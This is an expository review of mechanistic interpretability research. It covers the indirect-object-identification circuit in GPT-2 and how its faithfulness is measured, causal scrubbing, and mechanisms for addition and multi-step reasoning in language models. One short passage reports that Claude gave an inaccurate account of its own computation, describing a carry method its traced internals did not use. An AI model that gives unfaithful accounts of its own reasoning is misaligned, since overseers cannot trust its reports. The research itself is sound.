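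where each $s$ is 1 if the signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the signal concerns an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

Surprisingly, removing all three name movers reduced the preference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Wang and colleagues suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of the network, but they did not test this.

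"Interpretability in the Wild" left the feed-forward blocks running when it tested the circuit, and did not explain what they do. Removing any one of these blocks except the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first destroyed the model's ability to pick the right name. The ability therefore depends on something outside the circuit's 26 attention heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

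Wang and colleagues also proposed three ways to measure whether a circuit is a good explanation. All three use the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. In the intact model, this difference averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name scores higher in 99.3% of sentences.

Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit alone, with all other heads fixed at their average output over sentences with three unrelated names. Faithfulness requires that

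$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which is the origin of the often-quoted figure that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires that the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the circuit omits a backup, then removing the main component will cripple the circuit and leave the model almost unharmed. There are far too many sets to check them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of head, but a search for the worst cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the entire effect.

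Minimality requires that every component $v$ make a difference in at least some circumstances. For each one there should be a set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Every component passed, but some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness alone isn't enough to judge a circuit. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers, has a faithfulness gap of only about 0.1. This is smaller than the full circuit's gap, even though the simpler circuit is plainly less complete. This is probably because the negative name movers work against the correct answer, so a circuit scores higher without them.

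These numbers cover 15 sentence templates, with the two names in either order and 100 possible first names. In every template, one of two people gives or says something to the other. The logit difference compares only the two names, and the model gave the correct one an average probability of 49%. The circuit doesn't explain why the model predicts a name at all, because averaging over similar sentences preserves what they have in common, including that a name comes next.

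The researchers used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, the model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra mention of "John" instead lowered the figure to 0.4%. *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper’s algorithm isn’t*, a forum post, objects that the three-step rule gives no answer when both names are repeated. The model still preferred the correct name in more than three-quarters of those passages, so some other computation must be helping.

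### Causal scrubbing

Fixing other heads at their average leaves much of the hypothesis untested. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues did their work, describes a stricter test. The researcher must state which parts of the network matter and what each represents. The researcher then makes every replacement of activations that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, and measures how much of the performance remains.

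If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the test replaces its activation with the one from a randomly chosen input. If the component is supposed to represent a particular fact, the replacement comes from another input for which that fact is the same. For example, if the duplicate-token heads encode only where the repeated name first appeared, their output on the sentence about Mary and John should be interchangeable with their output on "When Lucy and Peter went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", because the repeated name first appears in the same place. The test makes all these swaps at once, working recursively from the output back to the input, so small errors in the hypothesis can accumulate.

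Redwood Research used activations from real inputs because cruder ablations can put the network in unnatural states, and because averages remove variation that the rest of the network may have to handle. Under this method, a simple, familiar account of induction heads in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction is useful. Adding several pathways to the account raised this to 86%.

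The IOI circuit did worse than its faithfulness score suggested. Variengien, who co-wrote the paper, found that it recovered 50% of the logit difference when all the feed-forward blocks were left active. A more specific version of the hypothesis, allowing only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, recovered 22%. The results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien concluded that the circuit was probably among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many more paths matter and nobody has a succinct description of them.

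A high score under causal scrubbing would not prove an explanation correct either. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can overrate a hypothesis that ignores inhibitory parts, as the faithfulness score did with the 13-head circuit. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote both papers, later said that no one had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and recommended judging interpretability by its usefulness in practical tasks. Another researcher replied that published explanations of modular arithmetic in small networks had held up quite well under scrubbing, so explanations of toy models, at least, can pass the test.

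### How the score depends on the method

The 87% also depends on seemingly minor choices of ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. In its tests of the IOI circuit, replacing averages with activations from another sentence lowered the score, while ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised it. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

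The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 out of 2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower figure. This also let sentences where the circuit's logit difference was too high offset those where it was too low, and there were many of both.

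Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the circuit must include whatever makes the model predict a name. When they use averages over similar sentences instead, the averages already supply that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but they require different circuits.

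The size of a circuit depends just as much on the faithfulness target. In the standard model from *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), 85% faithfulness on IOI took 1,000 connections, 90% took 4,000, and 95% took 16,000. A paper that stops at 85% will therefore describe a much simpler mechanism than one that continues to 95%. These figures fit Variengien's impression that a small core accounts for much of the behavior and a long tail of other paths accounts for the rest.

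### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one small set of connections in GPT-2 can do the IOI task on its own, though researchers usually speak of "the" IOI circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a small set that could do the task with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any of its connections. They found one set of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289, each about 4% of the total. Both chose the correct name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. The team also found 20 such sets, and one with just three connections. For each of those three, the search could find another good set without it.

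Backup heads can't explain this, because they take over only after damage to the main ones, whereas each of these sets works alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the intact model has many mechanisms for the task, and that a circuit is only one valid description among many. Their results show that accuracy and small size aren't enough to identify a single circuit. It is less clear that the model normally uses all of these routes, because a search through a vast number of combinations might find one that works in the stripped-down network but plays little part in the intact one. Accuracy is also a lenient criterion, because it requires only that the correct name score higher, by any margin.

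The opposite error is to find one circuit where there are two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, so the tasks depend on different connections. A standard search on an even mixture of the two nevertheless returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and a researcher could not tell from those scores that it combined two mechanisms.

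The same thing could happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues made seven versions of IOI, for example with three people instead of two, or with letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on related versions, for a total of 21 pairs across three models. In three pairs, each circuit worked on the other version's sentences. In 14, the transfer succeeded in only one direction, and in four it failed in both. None of the seven pairs in GPT-2 small transferred both ways. A one-way result may mean only that one circuit contains the other, so the four complete failures are the best evidence of different mechanisms.

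GPT-2 may use more than one procedure even on the original templates. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and one of the name movers responds to that mark. When the answer is the first name of the pair, the same name mover receives vaguer cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The descriptions are compatible with the strong position signal in the 2022 paper, but choosing the second name of a pair is a different procedure from discarding the repeated name.

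### Stability across training and scale

There is also evidence of the IOI mechanism in other models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies saved over 300 billion tokens of training. In models of all sizes, name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the models learned the task or just before. Individual heads sometimes lost their function later and others acquired it, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models used more components to carry it out.

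One kind of head, which suppresses repeated names, did change its effect. It reduces performance in GPT-2 small but improves it in Pythia, where it mostly suppresses the wrong name. The study looked for types of head that researchers already knew from GPT-2, and it accepted any circuit with at least 80% of the model's performance. Such a search can show that the familiar parts are present and useful, but it is much less likely to reveal an additional mechanism.

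A different method supports the same conclusion in newer models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for the directions in a model's activations that determine which of the two names it picks, without identifying the heads that produce them. It covers three sizes of GPT-2 as well as LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. Removing these directions reduced the separation between the two possible answers to 0.52–0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing random directions left it at 1.

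This suggests how stability could be compatible with the many circuits that Chen and colleagues found. Information about the repeated name may reach the end of the sentence by many routes and still take a similar form there. If so, a description of what the model computes could apply to other models even though a list of connections would not.

### What a high score permits one to say

The 87% figure means that, with the other heads fixed at their average output for similar sentences, the 26 heads produce on average 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. It doesn't show that the heads follow the three-step rule. That would require good results from a test of the steps themselves, and causal scrubbing gave poor ones. It also doesn't show that the model identifies indirect objects this way in general, which would require the same circuit to work in sentences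 with three people, in passive sentences and in sentences that repeat both names.

Finding a faithful circuit doesn't tell us what its parts do. Algorithms can now find circuits largely on their own, but Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, note that explaining the components is still mostly manual. They had AI agents try it on 84 very small transformers with known mechanisms, and the best agent's descriptions of components scored 0.59 out of 1. They left out IOI because an agent might remember the published answer. The worry is justified, since *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a response in which GPT-5 lists the main kinds of head in the circuit, though it credits the discovery to Anthropic.

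Extending the result to language ability is harder still, because 87% is a share of one score difference and doesn't measure how much of GPT-2's skill with English works in a similar way. Most of the language processing that the example sentence requires happens before the rule applies. The model has to recognise "Mary" and "John" as people and expect a recipient after "gave a drink to". The two-line program can do neither, so a person has to supply the list of names and know that the next word should be one of them.

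## How language models add numbers

Addition is a good test of whether researchers can explain a capability completely, because they can compare a model's computation with a familiar method. Children learn to add the last digits, carry if necessary, and move one column to the left. For small numbers, researchers can also check their explanation on every possible sum. The models they have examined mostly add in ways that aren't taught in school.

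### Adding on a circle

The most complete account is of a network far smaller than any language model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that sums wrap around after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network quickly memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

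By then the network was treating each number as an angle. For a modulus $P$, it places the number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/P$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of that angle. To add two numbers it adds their angles, using the formulas from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

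It then scores each candidate answer $c$ by turning back through the angle $wc$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For the right answer, what remains is a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1. Every other candidate scores less.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With $k=1$, each step is a seventh of a turn. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first two formulas give −0.22 and 0.97, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The scores for the seven candidates are:

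| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding a second frequency raises the correct answer's lead over its neighbours from 0.38 to 1.60, because the waves reinforce each other at the correct answer, 2, and partly cancel elsewhere. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies.

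Experiments support this account unusually well. Replacing 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy. Removing every frequency except the five in this account from the network's output lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of those five frequencies made the network worse than guessing. So the account describes the mechanism accurately, the network depends on that mechanism, and it covers every input the task allows. However, nobody has isolated the step in which the neurons multiply the cosines and sines.

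Other small networks may learn the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms.

Researchers can also fail to recognise a simple mechanism because they describe it in the wrong terms. Networks trained on modular *multiplication* seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much more complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks turn multiplication into addition with a kind of logarithm. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so adding the exponents gives their product, $3^5$, which is 5. When the numbers are described by these exponents, the networks need only a few frequencies.

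Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work on one small task, and that larger models have more circuits and bigger ones. Language models also learn addition from ordinary text, along with everything else they learn.

### A vote among crude rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, do arithmetic. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number, including the answer, is a single token. A few attention heads, of which six are enough for addition, copy the two numbers and the operation to the final position. Feed-forward blocks in the second half of the model then produce the answer.

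In each of those blocks, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) account for most of the block's contribution to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons for every pair of numbers up to 300 and saw stripes, bands and grids. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder, when the result's middle digit is 5, or when the two numbers are equal. Many also raise the scores of answers that fit the condition they respond to. The team called this a "bag of heuristics" because no single neuron computes the answer.

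The votes for 226 − 68 might go as follows. The first rule in the table belongs to a real neuron, and the others are invented examples of the same types. Each rule gives one point to every answer that fits:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 148 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
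| 153 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 156 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules, although each rule alone also allows other numbers. If the neuron for 130 to 160 failed to respond, 158 would tie with 168 and 178.

The first of the paper's two most prominent figures, 96%, is the faithfulness of the whole circuit, including all its feed-forward blocks, averaged over the four operations. It is based on the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any token. This is only a proxy for accuracy, since an answer that scored 24 and lost to one that scored 25 would still get 0.96 before rescaling. The second figure, 91%, is the proportion of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation that fit at least one rule on the researchers' list. Some of these labels are loose, because a neuron counted as a match if 60% of the sums that most activated it were the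 ones the rule predicted. Neither figure measures the share of correct answers that the labelled neurons produce, so it's easy to overstate how much of the model's accuracy those neurons explain.

The ablations are better evidence. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums usually fell less. They also tried removing a different set of neurons for each sum, choosing those whose rules fitted it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. Removing the same number chosen at random from the important neurons reduced accuracy much less.

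So the model depends on these rules to add, and they predict which neurons it needs for a particular sum. But labeling a neuron with a rule doesn't explain how the neuron comes to respond to a result between 150 and 180, or to a remainder, before the model has produced that result.

### Numbers on a helix

The way language models represent numbers before adding them may explain how they add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

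The team found that each number's position in the residual stream is close to a combination of one straight line and four circles:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

with a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods $T$. A line and a single circle together make a helix, like a coiled spring, and the authors use the same word for the version with four circles. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The one with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 100 gives a position among the first hundred numbers.

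In this representation, 36 + 59 becomes a sum of rotations. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six-tenths of the way round and 59 is nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which is the position of numbers that end in 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95 of a turn, which is the position of 95. This circle alone would be enough if the model were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, so small errors matter much less there.

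To check whether GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the first number changed, then inserted the position that their formula gives for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, while inserting the model's real activation raised it by 8.34. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix fit was worse for some other tasks, including division, so the model's representation of numbers probably contains more than a helix.

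The researchers describe GPT-J's addition in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices representing the two numbers to the final position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn this into scores for possible answers. With all but about 1% of its neurons fixed at their averages, the model could still complete 80% of the sums they tested. When the researchers replaced the inputs to that 1% with values calculated from their formulas, the model kept roughly three-quarters of that performance.

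This is close to the small modular network's method, and the explanation has the same gap. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers use the cosine addition formulas, but they could not isolate that computation. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well, and they think this model probably uses a modified method.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, gets from "36+59=" to 95. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features represent adding something near 57, then adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and finally a sum near 92. The other path finds the exact last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

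These two results determine the answer without a carry. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. The method works as long as the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If the estimate were 89, the method would give 85, which is wrong by 10.

The researchers call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table because it amounts to one memorised entry in the table of single-digit sums. A neuron that takes its input directly from the two numbers can't detect every sum that ends in 5 without also responding to other sums. Its input is the sum of one contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it responds to both of the first two, it must also respond to at least one of the others, which don't end in 5. But it can detect one particular combination of digits, and a later feature can respond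 to all the combinations whose sums end in 5.

When the team asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for that longer prompt still showed the two paths. The model had learned from its training text how people explain addition, and had separately learned how to add.

### One mechanism or several

The explanations based on rules, rotations and parallel paths overlap a great deal. A neuron that responds to the peaks of a wave with period 10 is responding to numbers with a certain last digit. One that responds to the line, or to a broad stretch of the circle with period 100, is responding to numbers in a certain range. In Claude, the path for the last digit plays the same role as the short periods, and the path for approximate size plays the same role as the long ones.

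*Close enough?* (2026) summarises work by Zhou and colleagues that found a similar division in a version of GPT-2 trained specifically on arithmetic. Its feed-forward layers used slow waves to approximate the answer, and its attention layers used fast waves to compute remainders.

The rules and the helix may describe one mechanism at different levels. The helix describes how the model represents a number, and the rules describe what individual neurons do with it. The best reason to think so is that both teams found evidence for their own account in the same model, GPT-J.

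Researchers still disagree about whether the model ever represents the sum as a whole. In the pure form of the heuristic account, many unrelated neurons each push the output towards particular answers, and the sum emerges only as the answer with the most combined support. In the helix account, the middle layers build one representation of the sum and later neurons read from it. For GPT-J, the evidence favours a shared representation, which the later neurons use when they each push the output towards particular answers. At some layers, a formula with nine terms for the sum captured what mattered at the final position better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

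The case is less clear for the Llama models, though *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) offers some support for the helix there. It studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, the model would first add 8 and 6 to get 14 and then convert this to February, whereas the small modular network would wrap around in a single step. The study isolated 28 neurons that write to waves of particular periods and that the model uses for all three kinds of question. But the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B also include patterns that the four circles don't describe neatly, such as remainders after division by 7 or 11. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares the heuristic and algorithmic accounts and concludes that a unified explanation is still missing.

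### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

An explanation of how a model solves "36+59=" would be of limited interest if the model used different components for "Ana has 36 apples and buys 59 more". In July 2026, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested for this in three Llama models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They wrote each problem as a formula, a line of Python and a short story, found the most important neurons for each version, and kept the neurons that were among the most important for all three.

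These shared neurons accounted for most of what the later feed-forward blocks contributed to arithmetic. When the researchers fixed the other neurons in those blocks at their averages, Llama-3-8B kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction with a few hundred neurons per layer from each list. Removing only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing random ones had little effect.

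One experiment used problems that the model solved in one form and failed in another. Such failures are common. Llama-3-8B, for example, solved 96.9% of multiplication problems written in Python, 75.4% of those written as formulas and 65.3% of those written as stories. The researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

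Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits, but the result doesn't quite establish this. The neurons are near the end of the computation, where many of them already promote particular answers. If they promote 95 in the successful run, copying their activity may insert 95 into the other run, wherever the original mistake occurred. The model could have misread the story and then correctly added the wrong numbers.

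The models seem to share the last stage of arithmetic across formats, but they may well reach it differently in earlier parts of the network, which the experiments left running normally. Naganna and colleagues cite a study by Mamidanna and colleagues in which a small set of attention connections could deliver the numbers to the final position in direct arithmetic but not in word problems or code. The shared neurons also don't behave identically in every format. On average, only 30.6% of them fell into exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, although the labels overlapped much more than expected by chance.

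The final stage also helps with text that contains no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude's feature for 6 plus 9 active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was predicting the year of publication, 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the next entry was the end of a time interval.

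### Whether a bag of heuristics is shallow

A set of crude rules can add small numbers exactly if together they leave only one candidate answer. So a model's ability to add small numbers is not necessarily fragile or illusory just because it is made of heuristics, a word people often use for shortcuts that give plausible answers without understanding.

Redundancy may even be why GPT-J adds numbers this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark calculated how accurate the model would be if it added using only the straight line in its representation of numbers. The line fits the numbers almost perfectly, but small errors would leave the model less than 20% accurate on sums up to 100, compared with more than 80% for the real model.

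*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding a general circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B gives us grounds to trust the model on untested sums, as long as the model keeps using that circuit and the circuit controls the output. This seems right, and a high test score alone could not justify as much trust. But the circuit covers a limited range of numbers, so the condition matters a great deal.

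The heuristic account predicts that wrong answers will usually satisfy most of the rules, so they should have the right last digit more often than chance. GPT-J's errors fit this prediction well. When it gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. A failure to carry could also make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that those errors were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. The model's final scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the highest-scoring wrong answers are those 10 above and 10 below the correct one.

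The account is less successful at predicting which sums the model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that the incorrect ones had, if anything, more neurons whose rules applied to the sum, though the neurons' total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. Knowing which rules apply to a sum is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will get it right.

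A rule for results between 150 and 180 does not help with a result of 40,000, whereas column addition uses the same table of single-digit sums for numbers of any length. GPT-J answered 80.5% of sums correctly when the numbers were below 100, but only 23% in the heuristic study, where they went up to 300. The prompts also differed, so the size of the numbers may not explain the whole drop. However, GPT-J's internal representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that an explanation for two-digit numbers may not extend even to three digits.

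For longer numbers, the model has to write its answer over several tokens, starting from the left, so it must account for any carry into the first token before it writes the later ones. Suppose each token holds three digits. The sum 234,499 + 512,500 is 746,999, but 234,499 + 512,501 is 747,000, so a change of one in the last digit changes the first token of the answer from 746 to 747. An estimate of the size of the sum, which worked well for 36 + 59, would have to be accurate to one part in several hundred thousand.

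*The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies sums of several numbers, proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity. Noise can push this quantity over the boundary between one digit and the next, making the output digit wrong by one. *Close enough?* describes the same pattern for ten-digit sums. These errors differ from GPT-J's errors of 10, so the account of small sums does not predict them without an additional theory of the carry.

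*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tests frontier reasoning models on adding two long numbers and finds another cause of errors. In GPT models, accuracy rises and falls regularly with the length of the numbers because of how software splits them into tokens. If it splits 1234567 and 890123 into groups of three digits from the left, the tokens are 123, 456, 7 and 890, 123. The model has to add the 7, which is a token by itself, to the 3 at the end of the token 123, so it must work out how the columns line up. A complete account of the neurons that add would not reveal this problem. *AI-rithmetic* also notes that the heuristic study covers only answers that the model computes in a single pass.

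The known rules can fairly be called "shallow" because their range is limited, but the word poorly describes how they work within that range. A model that writes out its working may also switch to a different procedure, because each written digit and carry becomes input for the next step. Claude's description of the school method was false for the 95 it produced in one pass, but it could be true of a longer answer in which the model writes the columns out.

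### From sums to mathematics

Arithmetic is a small part of what makes models good at mathematics. *The Shape of Addition* calls it a paradox that models solve difficult problems and still fail at long sums. The models that now prove research theorems can leave large calculations to a program, and many proofs contain hardly any. A researcher could therefore explain how a model does every addition and still know very little about how it finds a proof.

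The explanation shows how a model might use addition as a step in a longer calculation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the expression (4 + 5) * 3, and it correctly answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer 9, as they would in a simple sum. Other features detected the multiplication and activated a pathway that used 9 as an intermediate result. The model might use the same components in many longer calculations.

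None of these studies explains how a model decides that it needs to add, or which numbers to add. In the *Polymer* citation, Claude had to recognise the journal, connect its volumes with years, and retrieve a suitable starting date before it could add. Lindsey and colleagues leave the general question of how it does this to future work. In a word problem, working out what to add is often the whole difficulty.

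## Multi-step reasoning and planning inside Claude models

A circuit that copies a name or adds two small numbers does a single job. Much of what impresses people about language models requires several steps, each using the result of the last, and the circuits described so far don't show that such simple parts can explain it. Lindsey and colleagues studied more complex cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same 2025 paper that traced how the model adds 36 and 59. Two of them are a question that takes two steps to answer and a rhyming couplet in which the model seems to choose the last word of a line before it begins writing the line.

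### Building a readable copy of the model

To trace what happens in these cases, the team built a copy of Claude from parts that are easier to label than its neurons. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output of Claude's feed-forward blocks. Each of its 30 million features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and later ones. To label a feature, the team looked at the texts in which it was most active.

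The transcoder only approximates the real blocks, so for each prompt the team calculated its errors and added them back as "error nodes". These nodes can't be interpreted, but without them the errors in one layer would distort the next. The team kept the original attention heads, recording how strongly each position attended to the others in the real run and treating those weights as constants. With these corrections, the copy reproduces Claude's output on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

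Fixing the attention weights makes the rest easy to calculate. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which adapts the method to models that also process images, explains that once every non-linear part is frozen at its value for one prompt, the network is linear around that prompt. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then a product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; e_t^{\top} J\, d_s$$

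Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source, $d_s$ is the vector it writes to the residual stream, $J$ describes how the frozen network changes that vector on its way to the target, and $e_t$ is the direction the target responds to. In an invented example, a feature for Dallas has an activity of 2, and each unit of that activity adds 0.4 to the input of a feature for Texas. The connection then has a strength of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the Texas feature's total input is 1, the Dallas feature supplies most of it.

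The researchers draw these influences as arrows, remove the features and arrows that contribute little to the answer, and group related features by hand. The resulting attribution graph describes the copy, so to find out if Claude works the same way, they suppress or add features in Claude itself and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts. They chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects. Their method of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they give most weight to changes in what Claude writes.

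### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" may have appeared together so often in its training data that it needs no intermediate step.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas group and the capital group together activate features that promote "Austin". A shortcut exists alongside this route. The team then changed each part in turn:

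| Change inside Claude | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | The Texas features weaken, and Claude names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | The group that promotes capitals weakens, but the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the group that promotes capitals | Claude's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

The swap in the last row is the most informative. The researchers found the California features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones while Claude read the original prompt, and Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had recalled "Austin" from "Dallas" alone, the swap should have made little difference, so the result means that the second step uses whichever state the first step supplies. Swaps with places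 that are not US states also worked, but some needed a stronger injection.

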